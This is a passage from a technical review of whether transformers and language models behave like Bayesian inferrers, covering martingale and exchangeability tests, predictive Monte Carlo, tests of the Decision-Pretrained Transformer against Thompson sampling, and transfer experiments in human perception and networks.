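where J is never negative and measures the cost of having to use one ordering. Suppose the correct probability is 0.7, and the model predicts 0.6 after one ordering of the data and 0.8 after the other. The average prediction is exactly right, so the first term is zero, but each single prediction is wrong and the model loses 0.036 bits on average. This is what it means for a model to be Bayesian "in expectation" and not "in realization".

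Chlon and colleagues measured these losses on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. After 256 coin tosses, the 7B and 14B models were within 0.020 and 0.011 bits of the Bayesian prediction. Averaging over orderings reduced the gap to about a tenth of that. (All of these figures are for a mixture of 99% of the model's prediction and 1% of a uniform one, which prevents a very confident mistake from dominating the score.)

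These numbers are small, but they are weak evidence that the models are doing anything especially Bayesian. After 256 tosses, nearly every sensible method gives the same answer, as Chlon and colleagues acknowledge, so the informative cases are those with little data. After four tosses, the 7B model's order-averaged prediction was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequency of heads. But the raw frequency is a weak baseline, since it gives tails no chance after four heads in a row. A fairer baseline adds one to each count before calculating the frequency, and against that the Bayesian prediction's advantage fell to 0.017 bits. On a task with four symbols instead of two, the 14B model was slightly closer to the add-one rule than to the Bayesian prediction.

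Chlon and colleagues describe the narrow margin as expected, because the add-one rule is itself a posterior predictive. It is the urn's rule, (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), while their Bayesian reference is (w + 1/2)/(w + l + 1). After three heads and a tail, the two rules give heads probabilities of 0.667 and 0.700. Comparing them can show which prior better fits the model's predictions, but not whether the model reached those predictions by updating a distribution or by adding one to a count.

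Their regression results separate the rivals more clearly. With four examples, the 7B model's predictions were 0.77 bits from the Bayesian answer, which is not a small gap, but 1.43 bits from a least-squares rule that treats its estimated slope as certain. The Bayesian answer is closer because it is more spread out when the data leave the slope uncertain, and to some extent the model's predictions are too. The similarity method in the third section produces the same extra spread without a distribution over slopes.

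Averaging over orderings doesn't remove Falck and colleagues' objection either. Their statistics already average over orderings of the history, because they reshuffled the observed data for every continuation, and they still found violations. Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers without positional information, and the models' predictions were the same for every ordering of the history, to within rounding error. They call this exact exchangeability, but a model can ignore the order of past tosses and still drift, as the sharpened predictor does.

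Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, apply the martingale test to ordinary use. They asked Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions on common sense and had it answer each question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. They calculated each option's probability exactly from the model's output scores. On average, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then became stable. Starting the model with five answers it had given independently removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning it to be consistent also reduced the drift.

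Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, as Kim and colleagues point out. In this setting, a model can also easily pass the test without learning anything. A model that chose its first answer at random and then repeated it forever would have the martingale property exactly. If it gave option A a probability of 0.6 at the start, after one answer the probability of A would be 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest, which still averages 0.6. Kim and colleagues measure the model's output, although they describe the answer probabilities as its "internal belief state".

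Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the failed tests of Falck and colleagues in arguing that language models' "internal updating behavior" is generally not Bayesian. They propose a separate Bayesian controller that decides when to consult a model or a tool. This may well be sensible, since a controller has to work with the outputs it gets, and those are unreliable as beliefs whatever produced them. But *Position* infers from a model's outputs that its internal updating is not Bayesian, just as the argument from optimal choices infers from an agent's behavior that its internal process is Bayesian.

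The language models in these studies are all well behind current ones, so the results are more useful for interpreting such tests than for predicting how today's models would do.

### Recovering a posterior from generated sequences

Continuations can show which posterior fits a model's predictions, as well as whether any does. Aswadi and colleagues do this with predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics. By de Finetti's theorem, θ is the long-run frequency of an exchangeable sequence. So if a model continues a history for long enough, the frequency in the completed sequence is a sample of θ from the posterior that the model's predictions imply. Repeating this many times gives the whole posterior, and starting from an empty history gives the prior.

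Aswadi and colleagues trained a small transformer on coin tosses, with each coin's bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They gave it 32 tosses, 5 ones and 27 zeros. The exact posterior for the coin's bias is Beta(6, 28), which has a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. They had the network generate 450 more tosses, recorded the share of ones among all 482, and repeated this 1,000 times. The shares closely matched Beta(6, 28). When the network started with no tosses, the shares matched the uniform prior.

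A predictor that put all its probability on a bias of 0.176 would give the same probability for the next toss, but the share of ones would vary less across its continuations. The standard deviation would be only about 0.017, because every continuation would come from the same coin.

Aswadi and colleagues make a similar point with regression. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus a little noise, and the only example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 1. One prior for the two slopes is normal, and the other is sparse, meaning it gives each slope a high probability of being exactly zero. Both posteriors have a mean of (0.5, 0.5). Under the normal prior, values near the mean are the most probable, while under the sparse prior, (w₁, w₂) is probably close to (1, 0) or (0, 1). For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, both priors give a point prediction of 0, but the most likely outcomes are around 0 under the normal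 prior and around 1 and −1 under the sparse one. Comparing only point predictions therefore can't distinguish these posteriors.

The method can also reveal differences that don't appear in next-token predictions. In one set of experiments, Aswadi and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of balls in 12 colors, drawn from a fixed collection of urns, and varied the number of urns. A network could treat a new sequence as coming from one of the training urns or from any possible urn. As the number of urns grew, the recovered posterior shifted from matching the first treatment to matching the second. The networks' predictions on the same 16-ball prompts did not show this shift.

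The recovered distribution is meaningful only if the network's own sequences are exchangeable, or at least become so as they get longer. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify this, and they know of no practical way to do it. When the recovered distribution agrees with a known posterior, they treat the agreement as sufficient. In a regression experiment with unfamiliar prompts, it matched neither of the posteriors they expected, and they could not tell whether the network had departed from both or the method had failed. They also cite Nagler and Rügamer, who found that TabPFN, the prior-data fitted network for tables, fails the martingale test. Nagler and Rügamer therefore use its predictions only for the first step of each continuation.

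Even a perfect match leaves the network's internal state unknown. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the Pólya urn holds 6 balls for heads and 28 for tails. If someone keeps drawing from it, the long-run share of heads follows Beta(6, 28) exactly, and so does the copier's. The sharpened agent stores the correct posterior, but predictive Monte Carlo would not recover it. Each head the agent generates makes further heads more likely by more than the urn's rule would, so in the long run it produces only heads or only tails, and the recovered distribution would have all its weight at 0 and 1.

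The method recovers the posterior that a network's outputs imply. Aswadi and colleagues had to run the network 450,000 times to obtain this distribution for one history of 32 tosses, and no single run has to contain it. An agent that acts after those 32 tosses can use only what is available at that moment. The claim that the posterior is available then needs separate evidence from inside the network. Aswadi and colleagues cite a study that found such evidence by training a linear probe to read a posterior from a transformer's activations, but they leave open how the distributions recovered by the two methods are related.

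## Testing the action probabilities of agents that learn in context

Exchangeability and the martingale property concern a model's predictions of observations. An agent that chooses randomly among actions also gives each action a probability, which experimenters can test in much the same way. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is the obvious candidate for these tests, because an ideal version of it provably samples from a posterior. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that trained versions fail them.

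### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained DPT on simulated tasks with known best actions. In the simplest case, the task is a bandit with five arms. The simulator draws each arm's average payout uniformly between 0 and 1, and single payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. It then produces a history of up to 500 pulls by choosing arms at random, with frequencies that differ between histories, and adds a label, the arm with the highest average payout. The network outputs a probability for each arm after every pull. Its loss is

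−Σ over j of log M(a* | h_j)

where h_j is the history up to pull j, a* is the best arm, and M(a* | h_j) is the probability the network gives it.

By the first section's argument about predictions, the ideal output for an arm is the share of training examples beginning with the history h in which that arm is best:

M(a | h) = ∫ 1[a is the best arm for θ] · p(θ | h) dθ

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. These are exactly the probabilities Thompson sampling uses, so an ideal DPT that samples its arms from its own output is a Thompson sampler.

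Lee and colleagues prove a more general theorem, for tasks in which actions also change the agent's situation. Given the same past data, an ideal DPT and a posterior sampler produce every possible course of an episode with the same probability. (For these tasks the proof requires a change to training. The network must also receive the situations met so far in the episode and the best action in each. Lee and colleagues treat the version they trained as a practical approximation.)

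The theorem assumes that the network reproduces the training distribution's conditional probabilities exactly for every history. It also assumes "compliance", meaning the actions in the training histories may depend on earlier events but not directly on the latent task. If the simulator used the latent task to favor the best arm, the number of pulls of each arm would be evidence about which arm is best, and the network would learn to use it. A posterior sampler that learns only from payouts would ignore this evidence. Lee and colleagues trained one network on histories with extra pulls of the best arm, and it behaved differently from the standard DPT.

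*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) points out that *Supervised Pretraining* does not derive the exact fit from training. The training histories come from random pulls, whereas a deployed DPT produces its own, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee good output on the histories it produces in deployment. *Understanding the Training* addresses this by adding histories that the network has played itself to the later stages of training.

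On 200 new bandits, DPT's regret matched that of Thompson sampling and another standard algorithm. Lee and colleagues emphasize that they never trained DPT to explore. It explores because its output remains spread over several arms while the history leaves the best arm uncertain. The ideal output contains less information than the posterior, since it gives the probability that each arm is best but not how much better that arm is likely to be. Lee and colleagues describe DPT as "shortcutting" the usual procedure of updating a posterior and sampling from it.

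### Posterior sampling is not Bayes-optimal

Even a perfect Thompson sampler does worse than the Bayes-optimal policy. In the two-pull bandit from the second section, arm A's payout rate is uniform between 0 and 1, and arm B is known to pay 0.55. The optimal policy starts with A. Thompson sampling starts with A only 45% of the time, because there is a 45% chance that A's rate is above 0.55. If it starts with B, it again pulls A 45% of the time on the last pull, when it can no longer use anything it learns.

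| Policy | Expected wins |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.108 |
| Never exploring | 1.100 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.074 |
| Random | 1.050 |

Thompson sampling scores 0.40 on the scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1. It is weakest in short episodes. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) says it is poorly suited to problems that need little active exploration and may do badly when time is limited. Its advantage in long episodes is that it explores effectively without planning ahead.

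Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy also require different training. Ortega and colleagues show that a network learns Thompson sampling by predicting what an expert who knew the task would do. They consider it far more difficult to learn the Bayes-optimal policy, which requires rewards. The resulting agents behave differently. Mikulik and colleagues note that their Bayes-optimal bandit agent is deterministic, so it has no action probabilities to compare with those of a Thompson sampler.

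A small change to the loss can produce a third policy from the same posterior. According to *Understanding the Training*, a network that predicts the best action under squared error outputs the posterior average of the best actions. Suppose the best price for a product is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. This network would charge 2. If sales at 2 are the same in both cases, they provide no evidence about which price is best, so the network keeps charging 2 forever.

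### Two conditions on action probabilities

Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler more broadly than Lee and colleagues do. A network qualifies if some prior and some rule K give its action probabilities after every history:

π(a | h) = ∫ K(a | θ) · p(θ | h) dθ

K may depend on the latent task θ but not on the history. If K always selects the best action for θ, the agent is a Thompson sampler. The definition concerns only behavior. Chen and colleagues derive two conditions that every such network must meet.

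One test is to change the history without changing its sufficient statistic and check whether the action probabilities stay the same. When payouts are normally distributed with a known variance, the statistic consists of the number of pulls and the total payout for each arm. Payouts of 0.2 and 0.8 from an arm are then equivalent to 0.5 and 0.5. Two histories with the same statistic have the same posterior, so with K fixed they must lead to the same action probabilities.

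The other condition is a martingale property for actions. If the network continues a history with its own actions and payouts, each action's probability must stay the same on average. To see why, suppose a Thompson sampler bets on tosses of a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, and it has seen one head. It bets on heads with probability 3/4, the posterior probability that the coin favors heads. After another head, which it expects with probability 2/3, this rises to 7/8. After a tail it falls to 1/2. The average is

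2/3 · 7/8 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 3/4

DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate payouts for this test. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second output for payouts and trained two variants. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its payout. GDPT learns to predict the next action and payout in histories of a Thompson sampler's play.

### The test results

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of bandit: Gaussian, with normally distributed payouts; Bernoulli, with payouts of 1 or 0; and linear, with ten arms whose features are known and payouts that depend on two hidden weights. The histories came from either a fixed policy ("offline") or the network's own play ("online").

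For the invariance tests, Chen and colleagues either sorted each history's pulls in ascending order of payout or kept each arm's average payout and replaced the random variation around it. Bernoulli payouts can only be 1 or 0, so they only sorted those histories. Each test used 5,000 environments and compared the network's action probabilities before and after the change. For the martingale tests, they fixed a starting history and had the network generate 5,000 continuations. For both kinds of test, they used a paired Hotelling test, a version of the t-test for several quantities at once, and rejected the condition if the p-value was below 0.05.

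| Network | Invariance tests rejected | Martingale tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not applicable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Many p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The only two results that were not significant at the 0.05 level were for GDPT on Bernoulli bandits, with histories it had played itself. A history of 50 pulls with 100 more generated gave a p-value of 0.099, and one of 100 pulls with 400 more gave 0.094. All five tests that started from 50 pulls in this setting had p-values of at least 0.013, so none would be significant after a standard correction for running 80 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0006.

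Chen and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity to order caused the failures. They removed information about each pull's position from DPT and DPT′ and changed the architecture so that order could not affect the output. Sorting then made no difference. But on Gaussian bandits the networks still failed every replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to order is not the main cause.

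They limit their conclusions to behavior, as their definition requires. The objections in the rest of this section are not theirs and rest on calculations from the tests' published design, not on new experiments.

### What the p-values measure

A p-value depends on the number of samples as well as the size of the effect. Suppose sorting raises the probability of one arm by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across histories. With 5,000 histories, the p-value is around 10⁻¹²², even though few people would care about a shift of one percentage point.

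Chen and colleagues show the sizes of the shifts only in plots, but we can calculate a standardized effect from a p-value, because the Hotelling statistic divided by the number of samples is the square of the average shift in units of its own standard deviation. (With several arms, this is the shift in the combination of arms where it is clearest.) For DPT's invariance tests, the smallest effect is about 0.08 standard deviations, in a linear bandit. A p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹¹², for sorted Gaussian histories of 50 pulls, corresponds to 0.32 standard deviations, and p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ correspond to more than 0.5. These shifts are consistent, but we can't convert them into probabilities without knowing the standard deviation.

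*Universal priors* (2026), a study of transformers trained on statistical estimation, compares a transformer's distance from the exact Bayesian estimator with that estimator's own regret. It finds that the distance is remarkably small by comparison. Unlike a p-value, this kind of comparison shows whether a deviation is large enough to matter.

The invariance test can also miss large failures. It averages the signed change in each arm's probability over all environments, and the simulator for Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits treats all arms alike. Suppose an agent with two arms always adds 0.1 to the probability of the arm that comes last in its history. Sorting puts the highest payout last, which usually raises the better arm's probability. The better arm is A in half of the environments and B in the other half, so the changes cancel out and the agent passes even though its choices depend on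 order.

The same is true of any network that treats all arms alike, because each of five arms then has an average probability of 1/5 both before and after the change. The rejections on Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits therefore show that the networks' average probabilities for particular arm labels shifted. This shift violates invariance, but it is only weak evidence of how strongly the networks respond to order or noise in general. The linear bandit avoids this problem because its arms have different features.

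A better measure would be the average total variation between the action probabilities before and after a change, because opposite shifts in probability wouldn't cancel. It would also allow ordinary reshuffling. Chen and colleagues had to avoid reshuffling and other changes that leave the overall distribution of histories the same, because their measure, the average signed difference, is then zero for any network.

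### Histories that training almost never produces

An agent whose only memory is a set of exact counts and totals would pass every invariance test, so the failures are good evidence against that mechanism. They are weaker evidence against an approximate inference step learned from examples, because such a step could fail on histories as unusual as the altered ones.

If pulls arrive in random order, 50 different payouts come out in ascending order about 3 times in 10⁶⁵. In a Bernoulli history with 25 wins in 50 pulls, sorting puts every loss before every win, which happens by chance less than once in 10¹⁴ histories. Replacement is also a drastic change. In training, payouts vary around an arm's average with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the new variation is uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58.

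Rare histories have little effect on the training loss, as explained in the fourth section. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) makes the same point about transformers trained on simulated samples.

An explicit inference step could fail for the same reason. An agent might keep a count and a total for each arm and calculate a posterior from them, but record any payout above 1.5 as 1.5. For an arm with an average payout of 0.7, this lowers the recorded average by 0.0004 under the training distribution. After replacement, one payout in ten is above 1.5, and the same rule lowers the recorded average by 0.01. The agent has a separable inference step that is accurate in training, but the agent violates invariance on the altered histories.

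The order-invariant networks rule out order as the explanation for the replacement failures, but the unfamiliar spread of the payouts could still explain them. Chen and colleagues' standard DPT also differs from Lee and colleagues' original, which had no position information and was trained mostly on shuffled histories, so the sorting results may not apply to the original.

### An exact Bayesian that fails the action martingale

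In this version of the earlier coin example, the agent again has a uniform prior and has seen one head. It calculates the exact posterior and always bets on the likelier side, so it bets on heads with probability 1. Now the agent generates two more tosses from its own predictions.

| Generated tosses | Probability | Next bet |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2 | Heads |
| Heads, tails | 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/6 | Heads |
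| Tails, heads | 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6 | Heads |
| Tails, tails | 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6 | Tails |

The average probability of betting on heads has dropped from 1 to 5/6, so the agent fails the test, even though its posterior is correct and its predictions of the tosses have the martingale property. It fails because its choice depends on the whole posterior, while a posterior sampler acts on one value of θ at a time. Bayes-optimal policies also act on the whole posterior, so they will generally fail too. An agent can therefore fail the test even if it does exact inference and then chooses optimally.

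Passing the tests also doesn't require a stored posterior. The previous section's copier stores only its list of past tosses and picks one at random. If it bets on the side it picks, it fits Chen and colleagues' definition, with K(heads | θ) equal to θ, and passes both tests exactly.

### When generated payouts are too good

A more basic problem with the martingale tests of DPT′ is that an ideal DPT′ would fail them. DPT′ learns to predict the best action together with that action's payout. When it generates a continuation, it picks an arm and then produces a payout as if that arm were the best one. It adds both to the history, where they look like ordinary evidence about the arm.

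Suppose arm 1 pays with probability 0.5, and arm 2 pays with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely. Before any pulls, each arm has a 0.5 chance of being the best. If the network picks arm 1, it learns nothing about arm 2, and the probability that arm 2 is best stays at 0.5. If it picks arm 2, it generates a win with probability 0.9, because arm 2 is the best arm only when its rate is 0.9. A win raises the probability that arm 2 is best to 0.9, and a loss lowers it to 0.1. The average after one generated pull is

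0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1) = 0.66

A correct simulation would generate wins on arm 2 half the time, and the average would stay at 0.50. The error also grows with the length of the continuation. Every generated pull of arm 2 makes that arm look good on average, so in the long run the network predicts as if arm 2 were certain to be best.

Chen and colleagues' description of DPT′ confirms that its training target is the optimal action's own payout. They specify that the network outputs a normal distribution over payouts, but not whether that distribution depends on the arm the network has just picked. The conclusion is the same either way. If it does not, the network generates wins with probability 0.7, the average payout of whichever arm is best, and the probability that arm 2 is best still drifts from 0.50 to 0.58. All 80 rejections for DPT′, and its martingale failures in the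 order-invariant version, are therefore what one would expect from a network that had learned its training task perfectly.

GDPT doesn't have this problem, since it learns from the payouts of the arms that a Thompson sampler actually pulled. Its results are therefore the main evidence, but they aren't equally strong evidence for all three bandits.

On Gaussian bandits, the Thompson sampler that GDPT imitates starts from a normal prior, but the simulator draws the arms' average payouts from a uniform distribution. Lee and colleagues, who use the same combination, call their sampler "partially misspecified". With their settings, after two payouts of 1.2 from one arm, the sampler's estimate of that arm's average payout is 0.95. The correct estimate is 0.89, because no arm's average can be above 1. An ideal GDPT would choose actions using the first estimate and generate payouts using the second,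 so its action probabilities could drift.

The priors match on Bernoulli bandits, but a normal distribution can generate a payout such as 0.37. Training histories contain only 1s and 0s, so even a perfect fit to them does not determine how GDPT should respond to such a payout.

The linear bandit is the cleanest case because both its prior and its payouts are normal. An ideal GDPT would pass the linear tests if the Thompson sampler used the simulator's prior and the payout output accounts for the chosen arm. GDPT failed all 20, with p-values from 0.0005 to below 10⁻³⁰⁰. If both conditions hold, these failures are evidence that GDPT is not an exact posterior sampler. They don't show whether it has an approximate posterior.

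### Similar regret from different policies

Despite the failures, GDPT's regret on Gaussian bandits closely followed that of Thompson sampling. The same was true of its performance on histories that it had not played itself, where DPT′ also came close. The total variation between the networks' action probabilities and those of Thompson sampling nevertheless stayed above zero. (Some of this distance may come from the sampler's own prior, since an ideal DPT or DPT′ would use the uniform one.)

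Small differences in action probabilities often have little effect on regret. Moving 0.02 of probability from the best arm to one whose average reward is 0.05 lower adds 0.001 to regret per pull, or 0.5 over 500 pulls. *Distilled Thompson Sampling* (2020), which trains a policy to imitate a Thompson sampler, proves a general version of this. The imitator's regret is comparable to that of the best algorithm in a standard class, up to the sum of the imitator's errors at each step. The bound also covers any compounding of early mistakes, which change the data on which later choices depend.

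Errors can also noticeably reduce performance. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares exact Thompson sampling with a network trained on the same prior, where both search for the highest point of an unknown function. The network does slightly worse, which the paper attributes to incompletely learned posteriors.

Chen and colleagues measured regret in 200 environments but invariance in 5,000, so the invariance tests were five times as sensitive to effects of the same standardized size. The regret comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Either way, they are right that performance comparable to Thompson sampling doesn't by itself imply posterior sampling, for the same reason as with the never-exploring agents in the second section.

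## Changing the rewards, the prior or the question

Most of the tests so far keep the agent on its original task, but changing the task can also tell mechanisms apart. An agent that keeps its beliefs separate from its choices can apply the same beliefs to new rewards, while a policy fitted to one set of rewards should keep behaving as before. This kind of transfer test addresses the third condition for a separable inference step, that the same internal variable still works when the rewards or the question change.

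The idea comes from research on human perception. People often combine uncertain sensory information with past experience nearly as well as an ideal observer could, and vision scientists began to ask whether the brain works that way. *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) separates two uses of the theory, as a benchmark for performance and as a model of the process behind it. Maloney and Mamassian argue that near-ideal performance is necessary for the second claim but only weak evidence for it. They describe a process for combining perceptual cues that performs almost optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, explain that a learner can find out from feedback which response suits each stimulus. In effect, it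 stores a separate lookup table for each combination of prior and sensory evidence and never learns the probabilities themselves.

Maloney and Mamassian propose a stronger test, in which someone must do a new task in a familiar environment, or a familiar task in a new one, without further learning. A Bayesian can do this by replacing one component of the calculation, such as the reward, and keeping the rest. A learner who relies on a lookup table needs fresh feedback to build another table, because the table has no separate components to replace.

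### A less dangerous tiger

In the tiger problem, the five-state counter opens a door once the reports for one side are two ahead. That is optimal when the tiger costs 100 and the reports are 85% accurate. Now suppose the tiger costs only 20. At a lead of one, the posterior for the leading side is still 0.85, but opening the other door has an expected payoff of 10 · 0.85 − 20 · 0.15, or 5.5, instead of −6.5. If the agent opens at a lead of one,

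V₀ = −1 + 0.95 · V₁

V₁ = 5.5 + 0.95 · V₀

which gives V₀ = 43.3 and V₁ = 46.7. Listening once more at a lead of one would be worth 45.1, so opening is now optimal. The old counter still waits for a lead of two. It averages 9.1 each time it opens a door, but it spends so long listening that its return is only 31.8.

The reports mean the same as before, so an agent that keeps the full lead already has the information it needs. If an experimenter fits a new action rule to the unlimited counter, the agent opens at a lead of one and earns 43.3. The five-state counter can't benefit from this change because of the meaningless report that follows each door opening. After an opening at a lead of two, that report always returns the counter to 0. After an opening at a lead of one, it moves the counter to 2 instead of 0 half the time, which wastes a step. Opening at a lead of one would therefore earn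 31.4, slightly less than the old rule, and no other choice of one action per state does better than the old rule.

The table gives the results of this and three other changes, each made on its own.

| Change | Optimal rule | Return of the optimal rule | Return of the old counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open at a lead of two | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Tiger costs 20 | Open at a lead of one | 43.3 | 31.8 |
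| Tiger costs 300 | Open at a lead of three | 12.4 | −11.6 |
| Tiger is on the left 90% of the time | Open at a lead of one for the left or three for the right | 45.1 | 19.4 |
| Reports are 70% accurate | Open at a lead of four | −7.7 | −45.7 |

A change in the prior is nearly as easy to handle as a change in reward. If the tiger starts on the left 90% of the time, the correct odds that it is on the left are nine times what they were. After one "left" report, those odds are 51 to 1, and the agent should open the right-hand door. After two "right" reports, the probability that the tiger is on the right is only 0.78, so opening the left-hand door loses 14 on average. An agent that stores the old posterior can multiply its odds by nine just before it acts, without revisiting the reports.

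A change in accuracy is different because it affects the inference itself. If reports are only 70% accurate, a lead of two gives a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.97, and opening a door at that point loses about 7 on average. An agent with a separable inference step may still open the door, as the counter does. If training built the 85% figure into how the agent calculates its posterior, the posterior will still come out at 0.97. In the tiger problem, someone could correct the posterior afterwards, since each value corresponds to one lead. That may not be possible with several kinds of report of different quality. An agent can therefore meet the working definition and still handle a change in accuracy incorrectly.

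### A hidden octopus and a coin in a pond

The best-documented transfer experiments with people change the quality of the evidence. Kiryakova and colleagues asked 26 people to catch a hidden octopus by moving a net across a screen. Eight dots gave a rough indication of where it was. A white octopus and a black one each had a usual area, one narrow and one wide, which participants could learn from feedback. The best guess lies between the center of the dots and the center of the octopus's usual area, with a weight on the dots of

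σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ_d² / 8)

where σₚ is the standard deviation of the octopus's position and σ_d is that of the dots. For the octopus with the wide area, the ideal weight is 0.85 when the dots have a medium spread and 0.58 when they have a large one.

In the first three of five blocks, participants saw only small and medium spreads. They gave the dots less weight when the spread was larger or the octopus's area was narrower, as a Bayesian would. But they could have learned a separate weight for each of the four combinations by trial and error. The last two blocks therefore added the large spread. A Bayesian should give the dots less weight as soon as the large spread appears, whereas someone using a lookup table of learned weights would need feedback to learn a new one.

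The results fit neither prediction well. Participants gave the new dots slightly less weight than the medium ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10) and didn't grow with practice. In the second experiment of *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, 12 new participants were told beforehand that one octopus "tends to stay in a particular area" and the other moves around more. This time the difference was significant (p = 0.03). Both groups relied too much on the medium and large spreads. A third group that practiced with all three spreads from the start did too, so falling short of the ideal after a change is not by itself a sign of failed transfer.

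Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, correct for this by comparing each person with a Bayesian who has the same inaccurate estimates of the prior and the evidence. Their transfer score is the observed change in weight divided by the change this Bayesian would make, so 1 is full transfer and 0 is none. Participants tried to find a coin in a pond from the splashes it made. During the transfer phase they saw their task scores but not the coin's position, which made it hard to learn a new table.

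In the first experiment, participants saw a familiar prior and a familiar spread of splashes in a new combination. People who had learned two priors one after the other averaged 0.59, and those who had learned them together averaged 0.46, but the difference was not significant. The second experiment used a spread that participants had never seen. The median score was 0.85 when the new spread lay between two familiar ones and 0.35 when it lay beyond them. A larger replication found medians of 0.84 and 0.40. Individual scores varied a lot, and Lin and colleagues warn that the scores can become unrealistic when someone relies almost entirely on the splashes, as many participants did in this experiment.

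A simple lookup table can't explain why people adjusted at all, and an exact Bayesian would have done as well beyond the familiar range as within it. Lin and colleagues suggest that people learned a mapping that approximates the posterior where they have had practice and is less accurate elsewhere. Amortized inference similarly tends to be least accurate on rare questions. These experiments changed the evidence but kept the reward the same, so they don't rule out a separable inference step within the mapping.

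### Setting up the test for a network

Changing the reward is the cleanest test of the third condition, provided the change also alters the best choice. In the tiger problem, a lead of two is optimal for any penalty from about 29 to 122, so the old counter would pass a test with a penalty of 60. Experimenters should calculate the optimal policy before and after the change, and test the agent where the two policies differ.

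A higher penalty is also more informative than a lower one. With a penalty of 20, the agent only has to listen once and open the door on the other side, which a network could probably learn quickly from scratch. With a penalty of 300, the agent has to recognize a lead of three, and the five-state counter has no state for that.

The experimenter also has to decide how the network gets the new reward. If it has no input for the penalty, its first choices after the change can't be different, whatever it contains. There are three main options:

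1. Provide the penalty as an input. The network then has to practice with various penalties during training, which makes a pass harder to interpret.
2. Let the network keep learning under the new penalty, and measure how quickly it improves. This may change the way it processes reports as well as the way it chooses.
3. Freeze the network and fit a new action rule to its internal state. This is the most direct test of whether the old state contains what the new task needs.

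Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, changed the question after training. They trained a small network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues, with only the correct value as feedback. They then froze its hidden layer and connected it to a new network, which had to combine the same two cues with a third. The new network received the first two cues only through the frozen layer. To combine them correctly with the third, it needed information about their reliability as well as the value they indicated. It performed nearly optimally, so the frozen layer must have preserved most of the information about reliability, though the original task required only an estimate.

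Each option needs a control that has never been trained on the original task. For continued learning, the control is a new network with the same architecture and the same amount of training under the new reward. If it improves just as fast, the comparison gives no evidence that the trained network reused anything. For a frozen network, the control has frozen random weights. Random layers can preserve much of their input, so a powerful new action rule might do all the inference itself.

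A useful measure is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves. With a penalty of 20, the old rule earns 31.8 and the best rule earns 43.3, so an agent that earns 40 has achieved 71% of the possible improvement.

One can also change two things at once so that the best policy stays the same. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 20 and the reports are 70% accurate, a lead of two is optimal again, with a return of 6.9, and the old counter needs no adjustment. An agent with separate components might learn about the new penalty first and still treat the reports as 85% accurate. It would then open at a lead of one until it also learned the new accuracy, and its return would be −0.5 if it kept doing so. A temporary drop in performance is therefore evidence for separate components.

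Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, apply this idea to people, using pairs of priors and costs that have the same optimal policy. Their results supported a Bayesian strategy in an interval-timing task, but not in a visuomotor rotation task, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand. Whether people use a Bayesian strategy can therefore depend on the task. Similarly, a network that passes the test in one setting may use a different kind of mechanism in another.

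### Networks that infer the task and still fail

A network known to contain two stages helps show what a failed transfer test means. Mittal and colleagues built such networks and compared them with standard transformers that had about the same number of parameters. In their design, one network compresses the examples into a single fixed-size vector, and a second network receives this vector and the new case, but not the examples. The examples can therefore affect the prediction only through the vector, so the design meets the second condition for a separable inference step.

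The tasks included several kinds of regression and classification, and three that call for more complex rules:

- Raven's matrices, the visual pattern puzzles found in intelligence tests
- Alchemy, a game in which hidden rules determine how potions change stones
- predicting gene activity in cells after researchers have targeted one or two genes

Each task has a hidden quantity that explains the examples, such as the slope of a line, the rule behind a puzzle or the set of targeted genes.

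Mittal and colleagues expected the modified networks to do better outside the training distribution, because a standard transformer might rely on shortcuts that work only within it. On familiar kinds of problems, the standard version was slightly more accurate. For regression and classification, the harder test used cases from a distribution with three times the standard deviation used in training. In the other three tasks, the hidden quantity was a new combination of familiar parts, such as two genes that had never appeared as a pair. Both versions did much worse on regression, and the modified one lost slightly more accuracy. Both did fairly well on the remaining tasks, with little difference between them.

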